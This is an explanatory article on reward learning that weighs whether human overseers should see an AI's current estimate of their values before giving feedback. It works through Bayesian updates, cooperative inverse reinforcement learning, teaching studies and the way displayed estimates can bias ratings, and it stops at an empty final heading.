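# Should overseers see an AI's current estimate of their values when choosing what to teach it?

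## What a value estimate is and what it means to show it

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from how that person acts or responds, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer has written in advance. Researchers took it up because written objectives easily go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

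One long-standing method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from observed behaviour which objective would make that behaviour a good choice. The best known method today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict their judgments. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

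In both methods, an overseer, or teacher, gives feedback, and a learner, the system being taught, infers the objective from it. Between pieces of feedback, the learner holds a working estimate of what the overseer wants. This value estimate may be a single best guess or a probability distribution over possible objectives. It is different from the "value function" of reinforcement learning, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Overseers usually do not see the estimate. They judge another pair of answers, or perform the task again, without knowing what the learner has already inferred. A designer could show them the estimate first, but whether that is wise depends on how the learner turns feedback into an estimate.

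### Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and corrections

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues define the common kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the learner treats the performance as an example of the best behaviour. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two attempts or calls a tie. In a rating, the person scores a single attempt, say from 1 to 10. In a correction, the person improves an imperfect attempt.

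Metz and colleagues train on these in two ways. They fit ratings directly, training the reward model to minimise the squared gap between its predicted score and the person's. They turn the others into comparisons, treating a corrected attempt as better than the original and a demonstration as better than random behaviour.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, go further and treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. Someone who demonstrates a route has chosen it over every other route, and someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. People also tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a punishment can be treated as choosing the expected behaviour over the actual one. The weakness of this approach is that the learner has to assume what the unlisted options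 were, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference.

### From a choice to a belief

To learn from a choice, the learner needs a rule that connects choices to objectives. The standard rule supposes that people mostly pick what they value more, and that they slip less often when the difference is large. Write r for a possible objective and r(c) for the value it gives to option c. The probability that a person with objective r picks c is then

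P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′]

Jeon and colleagues call a person Boltzmann-rational if they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures the person's reliability. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option, so each choice rules out every objective under which another option would have been better. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard basis for a reward model.

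The learner runs this rule backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the belief before seeing the choice, and ∝ means the results still need to be rescaled to add up to 1. An objective's probability rises if the observed choice was more likely under it than under the alternatives. The updated belief then becomes the prior for the next piece of feedback.

Full updates of this kind often require too much computation, so many systems keep only the objective that makes the data most likely. Developers fit reward models for language models this way. The value estimate behind a chatbot is therefore typically a single best guess, spread across the weights of a neural network, with no record of how well other objectives fit the data.

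The formula also doesn't specify what "value" means when the options unfold over time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions. The usual one is the total reward collected during a clip of behaviour. The other is regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. In the paper's driving game, a car can collect more reward in one clip than in another while steering worse, in which case the two measures rank the clips differently. The difference largely disappears for single answers from a chatbot.

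### The meeting notes

Suppose an AI assistant writes up a manager's meetings. It considers three possibilities for what the manager values: only brevity (A), only completeness (B), or both (C). C is correct, but the assistant starts by giving each a probability of one third.

In lesson x the manager picks notes that list every decision over slightly shorter notes that leave one out. A manager who cared only about brevity would rarely do that, so the choice has a likelihood of 0.1 under A and 0.9 under both B and C. In lesson y the manager picks a one-page summary over three pages that add nothing except who spoke when. That speaks against B: the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. (For two options, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 means that β times the difference in value is about 2.2.)

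| Belief in | A: brevity only | B: completeness only | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After x | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| After x and y | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Since the priors are equal, lesson x leaves weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and C's share of the total is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47. Lesson y multiplies the weights again, to 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, and C's share becomes 0.81 ÷ 0.99, or 0.82. If the manager had repeated x instead, C's share would have reached only 0.50, because B explains a second x as well as C does.

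These numbers depend on the assistant's assumptions. If it assumed the manager was a less careful judge, with β times the difference in value at 1 instead of 2.2, the same two lessons would bring C only to 0.58. The list of candidates matters even more. If C were missing from the hypothesis space, the set of objectives the assistant can consider, the two lessons would cancel out, leaving A and B at 0.5 each, and no further feedback could lead to the true objective. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, therefore list as their first requirement that the learner can represent the person's true objective. They consider it unreasonable to expect this to happen by itself.

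### Literal and pedagogic

So far the manager has simply chosen the better notes, but people who know that a system is learning from them may act differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a person walking to a goal past a patch of grass. The learner knows that pavement is allowed and must find out whether grass is.

A literal teacher simply pursues the objective, so if grass is allowed, they are as likely to walk on the grass as on the pavement. A pedagogic teacher chooses actions to inform the learner, and so always walks on the grass when it is allowed. A literal learner interprets all feedback as if it came from a literal teacher, while a pedagogic learner assumes that the teacher chose the feedback in order to teach.

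The two learners can then draw different conclusions from the same walk. Suppose the person takes the pavement, the odds were even beforehand, and nobody ever steps on forbidden grass. The literal learner puts the chance that grass is off limits at two in three. The pedagogic learner is certain of it, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Similarly, in the meeting notes example, suppose the pedagogic learner assumes that the manager picks between x and y in proportion to how strongly each would make the learner believe in the true objective. Lesson x alone then puts B at 0.60 and leaves C at 0.33, because a manager who cared about both would have been just as likely to open with y.

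In their model of human teaching, Milli and Dragan give the pedagogic teacher an ordinary reward plus a bonus equal to a constant times the rise in the literal learner's belief in the true objective. If the constant is zero, the teacher has no incentive to teach, and if it is larger, the teacher has to keep track of what the learner believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a game between a person who knows the objective and a robot that does not, in which both earn the same reward. They prove that in some optimal pair of strategies, both the person's strategy and the robot's depend on the past only through the robot's current belief. The person in the model can work out that belief because both players share the same prior and see all the same events, but a busy manager is unlikely to do Bayesian updates in their head.

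### What a display can contain

A display is anything that reveals the value estimate to the overseer. After lesson x the assistant could show the manager:

- Its best guess. B and C are tied at this point, so a display with room for one line might announce that the manager cares about completeness alone.
- The full distribution: 0.05, 0.47, 0.47. This is easy with three candidates and hard with a continuous range of them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, compress a robot's belief into two numbers for each feature of the task, namely the average of the behaviour that the belief would produce and its spread.
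- Its uncertainty only, for instance a note that it cannot yet tell whether length matters.
- A predicted choice. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had a robot look towards the bin where it expected the teacher to put the next object, with a faster movement when the prediction was more confident.
- Behaviour, such as a draft of the notes for the next meeting.

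These are not interchangeable, because a predicted choice depends heavily on the question. With the same belief, the assistant would predict the manager's pick with a confidence of 0.86 for another pair like the one in lesson x, but only 0.52, barely better than chance, for a pair like the one in lesson y. The assistant can therefore seem to have nearly mastered the manager's values or to be guessing, depending on which pair it is asked about.

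Language models can put the estimate into words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant very close to the example. The user edits a draft summary, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, and the assistant retrieves that description when a similar document comes up. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) similarly prompts a model to list the preferences it infers from a user's revisions, and includes such a list in the next request for a summary. In both, the text is the estimate, or at least the part that affects the next draft, and the user could read and change it.

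*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) instead translates the model's estimate into words. Its preference model works on text that an encoder has turned into 4,096 numbers, which nobody can read. The method finds a handful of directions among those numbers that match ideas such as "privacy" or "emotional depth", and phrases the model's inferences as statements that people can affirm, remove or edit. After each choice, people see only what the model inferred from that choice. They see the accumulated profile at the end.

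Overseers learn something about the estimate even without a screen that displays it. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish explicit communication, where designers extract a signal about what the robot has learned, from implicit communication, where people watch the robot act and draw their own conclusions. Anyone who rates or corrects a learner's latest attempt has seen a product of its current estimate. So has anyone who edits its work. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that the user starts from the assistant's draft, which can limit the quality of the final text. To give strictly blind feedback, without any sight of the estimate, the manager would have to write notes from scratch or compare notes produced without using the assistant's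 current estimate.

The information revealed this way is partial and sometimes misleading. Habibian and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn the height, it shows a person two motions at clearly different heights, one of which also fails to stack the dishes. The person concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking.

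### More informative, more biased

Feedback is more informative when it moves the learner further towards the true objective. In the meeting notes example, informativeness is how much the feedback raises the assistant's belief in C. After lesson x, lesson y raises that belief by 0.34, while a second x raises it by 0.02. At the start, the two lessons would have raised it equally, so informativeness depends on both the feedback and the learner's current belief.

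Feedback is more biased when it changes with the display while the objective stays fixed. The manager wants the same notes as before, but would have responded differently if the screen had shown something else. (If the display persuades the manager that brevity never mattered, the objective itself has moved, and that is a different problem.)

Feedback can be biased in this sense without being wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to bring the preferences people express closer to the rule that the learning algorithm assumes. They do this through training and interface design, and leave the underlying reward function unchanged. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues consider people who train a virtual dog and judge the same step more kindly if the dog behaved badly before. They interpret this feedback as how much better or worse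 the step is than the dog's current behaviour. If trainers do give feedback of this kind, an algorithm built to expect it converges on behaviour that is at least locally optimal. The same feedback can mislead an algorithm that treats it as a fixed rating of the step.

One display can make feedback both more informative and more biased. Suppose that, without a display, the manager would follow lesson x by judging another pair like the one in x. The display shows that B is still plausible, so the manager judges a pair like the one in y instead. The display has therefore changed the feedback. If the manager still picks the better notes nine times in ten, the assistant's belief in C ends up at 0.75 on average, including the times the manager picks wrong, compared with 0.48 without the display.

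The display could also influence the manager's answer. If it suggests that the manager prizes completeness, the chance of picking the short summary might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 while the assistant still assumes 0.9. The average belief in C would then drop to 0.60, which is still better than with blind feedback. If the chance of picking the short summary fell below about 0.53, the manager would have taught the assistant more by repeating lesson x blind.

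## The case for showing the estimate

Most of the case for showing the estimate comes from researchers who build robots that learn from ordinary people. Huang and colleagues argue that if a robot shows what it has learned, a teacher who understands how it learns can pick the examples that teach it best. Habibian and colleagues look for systems that close the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned.

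A display can improve teaching in this way only if the best next lesson depends on what the learner already believes, teachers who can't see that belief guess it badly, and the display corrects their guess.

### The best next lesson depends on the learner

The manager from the last section wants meeting notes that are both brief and complete (C). Suppose earlier users have left two copies of the assistant with different leanings. One gives a probability of 0.8 to "brevity only" (A) and 0.1 each to "completeness only" (B) and C. The other gives 0.8 to B. The manager has time for one lesson, either x, which is evidence against A, or y, which is evidence against B.

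| Starting belief (A, B, C) | Belief in C after lesson x | Belief in C after lesson y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

For the first assistant, lesson x leaves weights of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.09, so C's share is 0.09 ÷ 0.26, or 0.35. Lesson y leaves 0.72, 0.01 and 0.09, so C's share is 0.09 ÷ 0.82, or 0.11. These shares are reversed for the second assistant. A manager who is equally likely to face either assistant and can't tell them apart gets an average share of 0.23 with either lesson, but one who can tell them apart gets 0.35 every time by choosing the right lesson for each.

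Knowing the assistant's starting belief helps when the manager can't cover everything evenly, as is usual when an objective has more than two parts. With two lessons, the manager here can give both x and y, after which both assistants put 0.50 on C, so knowing the starting belief doesn't help. With three, a manager who knows that the assistant leans towards brevity gives x twice and y once, which brings C to 0.83, while a manager who guesses which lesson to repeat averages 0.68. With four, giving each lesson twice is best for both assistants, so knowing the belief again makes no difference.

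A harder objection is that the assistant knows its own belief and could choose the lesson itself, which is called active learning. An assistant that asked the question it expected to learn most from would ask for x when it leaned towards brevity and for y when it leaned towards completeness. The informed manager would make the same choices, so the display adds nothing in this case. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, say that active learning can complement good teaching but not replace it, since an ideal teacher can in theory use the fewest examples. Unlike the learner, the teacher knows the target. The learner also can't design a question about an objective missing from its hypothesis space.

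### A game in which only the person knows the reward

The same point holds more generally in the game from the last section, which is formally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this game, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows θ, the number or set of numbers that the reward depends on. A solution is a pair of strategies that earns the highest expected total reward. No rule tells the person to teach, but the person has a reason to, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

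In this game, each of the person's actions earns some reward directly and also changes the robot's belief, which determines what the robot does later. If two histories leave the world in the same state and the robot with the same belief, the future looks the same, so the person can ignore which history occurred. If the beliefs differ, the same action can have different consequences.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each player a rule for acting on their private information. Since θ is the only private information, the coordinator needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. This turns the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything.

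Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why ignoring the learner can be a mistake. A person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. An expert who ignores the learner makes two staples and earns 1.02, where one of each would have earned 1.00. The robot expects this kind of expert, so it concludes that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and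 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while an expert who ignores the learner does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Now suppose the robot already knew that θ was between 0.45 and 0.55. It would make 50 of each whatever the person did, because its average estimate of θ would have to be below 0.44 for making only staples to be better. The person might as well make two staples and gain the extra 0.02. The person's objective is the same in both cases, but the best action changes because the robot's belief is different.

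Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. An expert demonstration goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visits other valuable areas as well. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot learned better from the teaching demonstrations on all three measures. However, the teachers were programs that planned their demonstrations around the robot's learning algorithm.

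### What these models assume the person knows

The person in a CIRL game knows the robot's belief without being shown it, because the two players share a prior and observations. They also agree on their strategies before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow an agreed strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the person's knowledge to make the game much faster to solve. Since the person has full information, a planner can work out their best response to each robot plan directly, without searching through every rule they might follow. With four possible human actions and ten possible recipes, this cuts the computation in each planning step by a factor of about a million. Their method also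 allows the person to fail to pick the best action, but it still assumes that the person takes the robot's planned response into account when evaluating every action.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, bring in a model of how people reason. They begin with an infinite regress. The robot has a belief about the person's objective, the person has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief about that, and so on. CIRL escapes the regress by assuming perfectly rational players who coordinate in advance. Fisac and colleagues borrow a different escape from research on how people teach each other. They suppose that the person picks action a with probability

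P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b; θ))

where b is the robot's belief and Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action. This is the choice rule from the last section with one change: Q includes what the action does to the robot's belief and therefore to its later help. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates b.

This is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues look for values and interpretations that are consistent, and solve the game backwards from the last step. More than one such pair can exist. For example, if the robot takes a blue button to mean "fetch the red object", a person who wants the red object should press blue, and the two will cooperate well.

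They tested the method in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. With a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the person and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time. When the person instead acted as an expert who ignored the robot's inferences, and the robot interpreted the actions accordingly, they succeeded 46% of the time. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

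These results are weaker evidence for showing the estimate than they seem, because the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation change together. In one of the paper's examples, the person wants soup and the robot expects salad. The person waits when a salad-maker would have added spinach, but the robot infers that the meal is soup only when it assumes that the person is teaching. The person acts the same way whether or not the robot makes that assumption, so the whole improvement here comes from the robot's interpretation.

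The person's knowledge of b also remains an assumption. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the person "cannot directly observe" b, but suppose that the person can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treat any errors as random noise in the person's choices. Random noise does limited damage because the person still picks the right lesson most often, but a consistent error is worse. A manager who mistakes the assistant that leans towards brevity for the other one will choose lesson y every time and leave C at 0.11. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that the mismatch between how people mean to teach and how robots learn is systematic.

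*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) drops the assumption that the person knows the robot's belief. In its model, the person has to estimate that belief from what the robot does, and the estimate can be wrong. The simulated person forms the estimate by particle filtering, holding 100 guesses about the robot's belief and updating each one as the robot would update its own. Guesses that predicted the robot's latest action well are copied, and the others tend to drop out. The person then teaches according to the resulting estimate.

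In a cooking game and a grid game, robots taught this way came closer to the person's true preferences than robots using three other methods. The most relevant of those methods also allowed for human error but left out the person's estimate of the robot's belief. Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the person started with a random estimate. The estimate took about 80 exchanges to match the robot's belief when the person was very reliable (β = 10) and about 260 when the person was less reliable (β = 1). A display could in principle show the person the robot's belief immediately, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

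Li and colleagues also found that the most reliable simulated person learned the robot's belief fastest but taught the robot the true preference less well than a somewhat less reliable one (β = 5). They conclude that agreement about the robot's belief is necessary for value alignment but not sufficient, since the person must also choose informative actions. Outside their model, such agreement isn't always necessary. In the original meeting notes example, lessons x and y bring C to 0.82 even if the manager knows nothing about the assistant's belief.

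### How well teachers guess

These models show what a teacher could gain from knowing the learner's belief. How much a display would add depends on how well people can guess that belief without one.

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) asked 20 adults to teach a simple rule: a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it. The teachers chose about eight examples each and, on average, rated their confidence that a newcomer would learn from them at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers showed each set of examples to ten learners. Only half of the 200 learners could predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake. Some thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the letters had to spell an English word.

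The examples themselves were mostly good. A computer model that considered only 30 simple rules identified the right one from the examples given by 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, it succeeded with only five teachers' examples. The researchers then showed 200 new learners two similar machines first, so that they knew what kind of rule to expect. With the same examples, 75% of these learners stated the correct rule, up from 52%.

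So the teachers' main mistake was misjudging which ideas the learners were considering. Showing them a list of those ideas could have fixed this, but showing only the learner's best guess might not have. Such a list should be easier to produce for an AI with a small, explicit hypothesis space than for a person, whose ideas nobody has written down.

There is also evidence that people are good at this. Aboody and colleagues describe an earlier task in which teachers had to convey the size and position of a rectangle with two markers, and nearly all put the markers in opposite corners. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples, and report that regions involved in thinking about other minds represented what the learner believed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment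 in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Shi and colleagues mention an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that models people as updating their picture of what a group of robots believes while correcting the robots. *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching* (2024) found in two experiments with 312 adults that teachers take learners' background knowledge into account.

But the teachers in that last study also had help from the learners' feedback, which they used to adjust their examples. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they knew. In the terms used here, that feedback is a display. A reward model that only takes in comparisons gives its teacher no such feedback. Guessing what a learner knows is also tiring. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* notes that this kind of reasoning can be very effective but takes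 a lot of mental effort, and that teachers can fall back on easier rules of thumb. Overseers who have to judge many pairs of answers have good reason to use such rules.

### Whether a display corrects the guess

Sena and Howard tested a display on thirty people with no background in robotics or machine learning. The participants guided a small robot arm through a maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. In one condition, they saw nothing of what the robot had learned. In another, after each demonstration they saw a map of the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red.

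The researchers scored teaching by how much of the task the robot mastered relative to the number of demonstrations. The median score rose significantly, from 7.6% without the map to 13.4% with it. A third condition added rules for choosing the next demonstration, such as working outwards from successful paths into the area with the most failures. The median was then 14%, not significantly better than with the map alone, so people apparently needed little further advice once they could see where the robot failed.

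The researchers' software could colour each path on the map because it had a definition of success. An assistant that is still learning what the manager wants has no such definition, so it can only show its current estimate of the manager's values and leave the manager to spot the errors. Displays can also be slow. In Sena and Howard's second experiment, a robot learned to remove plants from a tray of 100, and each attempt took about 25 seconds. Watching it try every plant would have taken over 40 minutes, so one condition showed only the four corners and the centre.

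Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, give more reason to doubt that every kind of display is good enough. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each lesson, participants showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. If the tokens were all blue, for instance, the robot learned "blue". After every fifth lesson, all participants watched the robot attempt the puzzle, which showed them some of what it had learned.

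One group received no other feedback and taught the robot 68% of the concepts on average. A second group also found out after each lesson whether the robot had learned anything, and reached 73%, which was not significantly better. A third group saw a language model's judgment of how well the concept the robot had learned matched the one they had meant to teach, and reached 81%. Its lead over the second group was only just significant on a one-sided test.

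The third group taught better without feeling that they understood the robot better. All three groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.3 out of 5 when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned. This was a self-report, not a test of their knowledge, but it suggests that a display can improve teaching without correcting the teacher's overall picture of the learner. Telling people that a particular lesson has gone wrong may be enough. For the meeting notes, that would mean telling the manager what the assistant inferred from the last choice, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, and letting the manager compare it with what they meant.

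### Knowing when to stop

A display can also help overseers decide when to stop teaching, even when it doesn't improve the next lesson. Habibian and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, people can't predict what a robot has learned to do until they have deployed it and tested it extensively. Someone who can't see what the learner has learned may stop too early or waste effort on lessons that no longer change anything. A manager who sees that the assistant puts 0.82 on C can decide whether that is good enough to stop.

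The display can also reveal that the learner will never succeed. Suppose the assistant's hypothesis space contains only A and B, and the manager alternates between lessons x and y. The assistant's belief in "completeness only" rises to 0.9 after each x and falls back to 0.5 after each y. Without the display, the manager would just keep giving lessons, but a manager who sees this happen several times has good reason to suspect that something is missing and to call the developer.

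The display is more useful if it names the objective the assistant favors as well as its level of uncertainty. If the manager happened to give two lessons like x in a row, the same assistant would be 99% sure that only completeness matters. The manager could see from the named objective that the assistant had learned the wrong thing, whereas the level of uncertainty alone would suggest that teaching was nearly finished.

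However, this argument from oversight doesn't require the manager to see the estimate before every lesson. The manager could give a batch of feedback without seeing the estimate, look at it afterwards and then decide whether to continue.

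## The case for collecting feedback blind

Researchers who treat ratings and labels as measurements would prefer that overseers give feedback in batches, without seeing the AI's estimate. They worry that showing the estimate to help an overseer choose the next lesson will also change the overseer's answer.

The argument for collecting feedback blind follows from the update rule in the first section. A choice changes the learner's belief only if it is more likely under some objectives than under others. If the manager endorsed whatever estimate the screen showed, the manager would give the same answer under every objective, so the answer would give the learner no evidence about which objective is correct.

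Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, use "preference independence" for the requirement that a rating depend on the person's judgment of the item and not on the system's prediction. They study services that recommend films or songs. A film service, for example, shows the user a predicted rating, the user watches the film and rates it, and the service trains on that rating. They do not object to the prediction influencing which film the user chooses, since that is its purpose. They call its effect on the later rating "preference pollution". In the meeting notes example, a harmless display would help the manager choose between lessons x and y without affecting which notes the manager then picks. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether people can use a prediction to make a choice without letting it affect their later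 feedback.

This can go wrong even when the manager is careful. A manager who is unsure how long the notes should be might sensibly rely on the learner's estimate, which is drawn from fifty of the manager's own earlier judgments. But the learner has already counted those judgments, so it counts them a second time when it learns from the new feedback.

### A guess that confirms itself

A small model, offered as an illustration, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the assistant is learning a single number, the manager's preferred length for the notes. The true value is θ. Before each report the screen shows the current estimate m, and the manager reports

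r = (1 − λ)θ + λm + noise

where λ is the pull of the display. At λ = 0 the manager ignores the screen, and at λ = 1 the manager repeats it, give or take the noise, which averages zero.

The learner ignores λ and averages all the reports, counting its starting guess as one report. Report number n therefore moves the estimate by 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the report and the old estimate. On average that gap is only (1 − λ) times the distance from the old estimate to the truth, so the report multiplies the expected error by

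1 − (1 − λ)/(n + 1) = (n + λ)/(n + 1)

With blind feedback, these factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product after n reports is 1/(n + 1). At λ = 0.5 they are 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on, and their product shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n.

| Pull of the display (λ) | Initial error left after 10 reports | After 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 11% |
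| 0.75 | 59% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the manager wants three pages and the assistant starts at two, the estimate after 100 reports averages 2.89 pages with λ = 0.5 and 2.99 with blind feedback, a difference nobody would notice. The difference matters more when the starting guess is far off or reports are few. The error eventually vanishes for any λ below 1, but at λ = 0.5 it takes about 13,000 reports to remove as much of it as 100 with blind feedback.

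The learner has no sign that anything is wrong. It has counted 101 reports in either case, so it is equally confident. At λ = 0.5 it also underestimates the random error in its estimate, which after 100 reports is about twice what it calculates. This happens because a mistake in an early report changes the display, which pulls later reports in the same direction.

Simulations of recommender systems also support collecting feedback blind. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* retrains a simulated system on ratings that its own predictions have biased. The system's predictions get worse over time, and large biases do disproportionate harm.

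The obvious objection is that a learner that knows λ can undo the bias. It subtracts λm from each report and divides by 1 − λ:

(r − λm) ÷ (1 − λ) = θ + noise ÷ (1 − λ)

This removes the displayed estimate from the result but adds noise. At λ = 0.5, the noise doubles and its variance quadruples, so the learner needs 400 reports to average it down as far as 100 blind ones would. The extra reports may be worth collecting if the display improves the choice of lessons.

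But the learner has to estimate λ. Suppose the screen shows two pages and the reports average 2.5. The manager might want three pages and be reporting a number halfway between that and the display, or want 2.5 and be ignoring the display. To tell these apart, the learner could vary the display, which means showing the manager numbers other than its actual estimate. It could also collect some reports blind, which concedes part of the argument for blind collection. *Longitudinal Impact* found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, and tested two methods that gather other information. An average pull isn't enough either if people differ. Adomavicius and colleagues report a pull of about 0.35 for ratings on a five-star scale, but a learner that applied this figure to a manager with a pull of 0.7 would leave much of the bias in place.

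Blind feedback may not measure a settled value either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's responses when labelling data for language models often reflect no genuine preference. If the manager has never formed a view on length, there is no θ to recover. The paper suggests checking how consistent a person's attitude is. That check is easier to trust with blind answers, because a manager with no view will tend to give scattered answers blind but could give very steady ones by following the estimate on the screen.

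### When two overseers agree

Developers often check a label by asking a second person. Agreement between the two is reassuring if they are likely to make different mistakes, but much less so if both saw the same suggestion.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators read quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and tagged them with themes, such as family influence or mistrust. Five people tagged each quote independently. Some saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4, and others saw none.

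Among people who saw no suggestions, only 8% of the tags GPT-4 had picked were applied by all five annotators. When the interface highlighted those tags in advance, the figure was 38%. The researchers also graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels using F1, a score that counts both missed and wrongly added tags and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had read its suggestions.

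GPT-4's suggestions also made annotators more likely to identify "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination. Unaided annotators found it in four of the 200 quotes, while those who read the suggestions found it in 19. A learner trained on the second set of labels would form a rather different picture of what the community cared about.

The suggestions may have reminded annotators of themes they had missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because the task has no agreed right answers and annotators failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without help. But even if the suggestions were right, the extra agreement is poor evidence that they were, since they helped produce it.

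In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) work out how a system should count agreement when reviewers may share a bias. To put illustrative numbers on their model, suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right and a 30% chance of benefiting from such a bias, perhaps because it picks the longer of two answers. An unbiased reviewer approves a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A biased reviewer approves a right label 98% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time.

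When two reviewers approve the label, a system that treats them as independent and unbiased raises its confidence from 0.60 to 0.96. A system that allows for their shared bias raises it only to 0.83, because two biased reviewers could also approve a wrong label.

Further reviews widen the gap. If the label is wrong and the reviewers are biased, Yang and colleagues prove that the first system becomes ever more certain that the label is right. The second system's confidence in the label settles at 0.78. More reviews can't improve on that, because biased reviewers approve this wrong label exactly as often as unbiased reviewers would approve a right one.

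Asking someone for a fresh label may be more useful. Yang and colleagues prove that a fresh label can separate the two explanations where another approval can't, as long as the bias affects the two kinds of judgment differently. This partly supports blind feedback, because reviewers have to see the current answer to approve it but can give a fresh label without seeing it. But hiding the estimate removes only the bias that the estimate causes, so reviewers who all favour longer answers will still favour them.

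### Exaggerating to move the average

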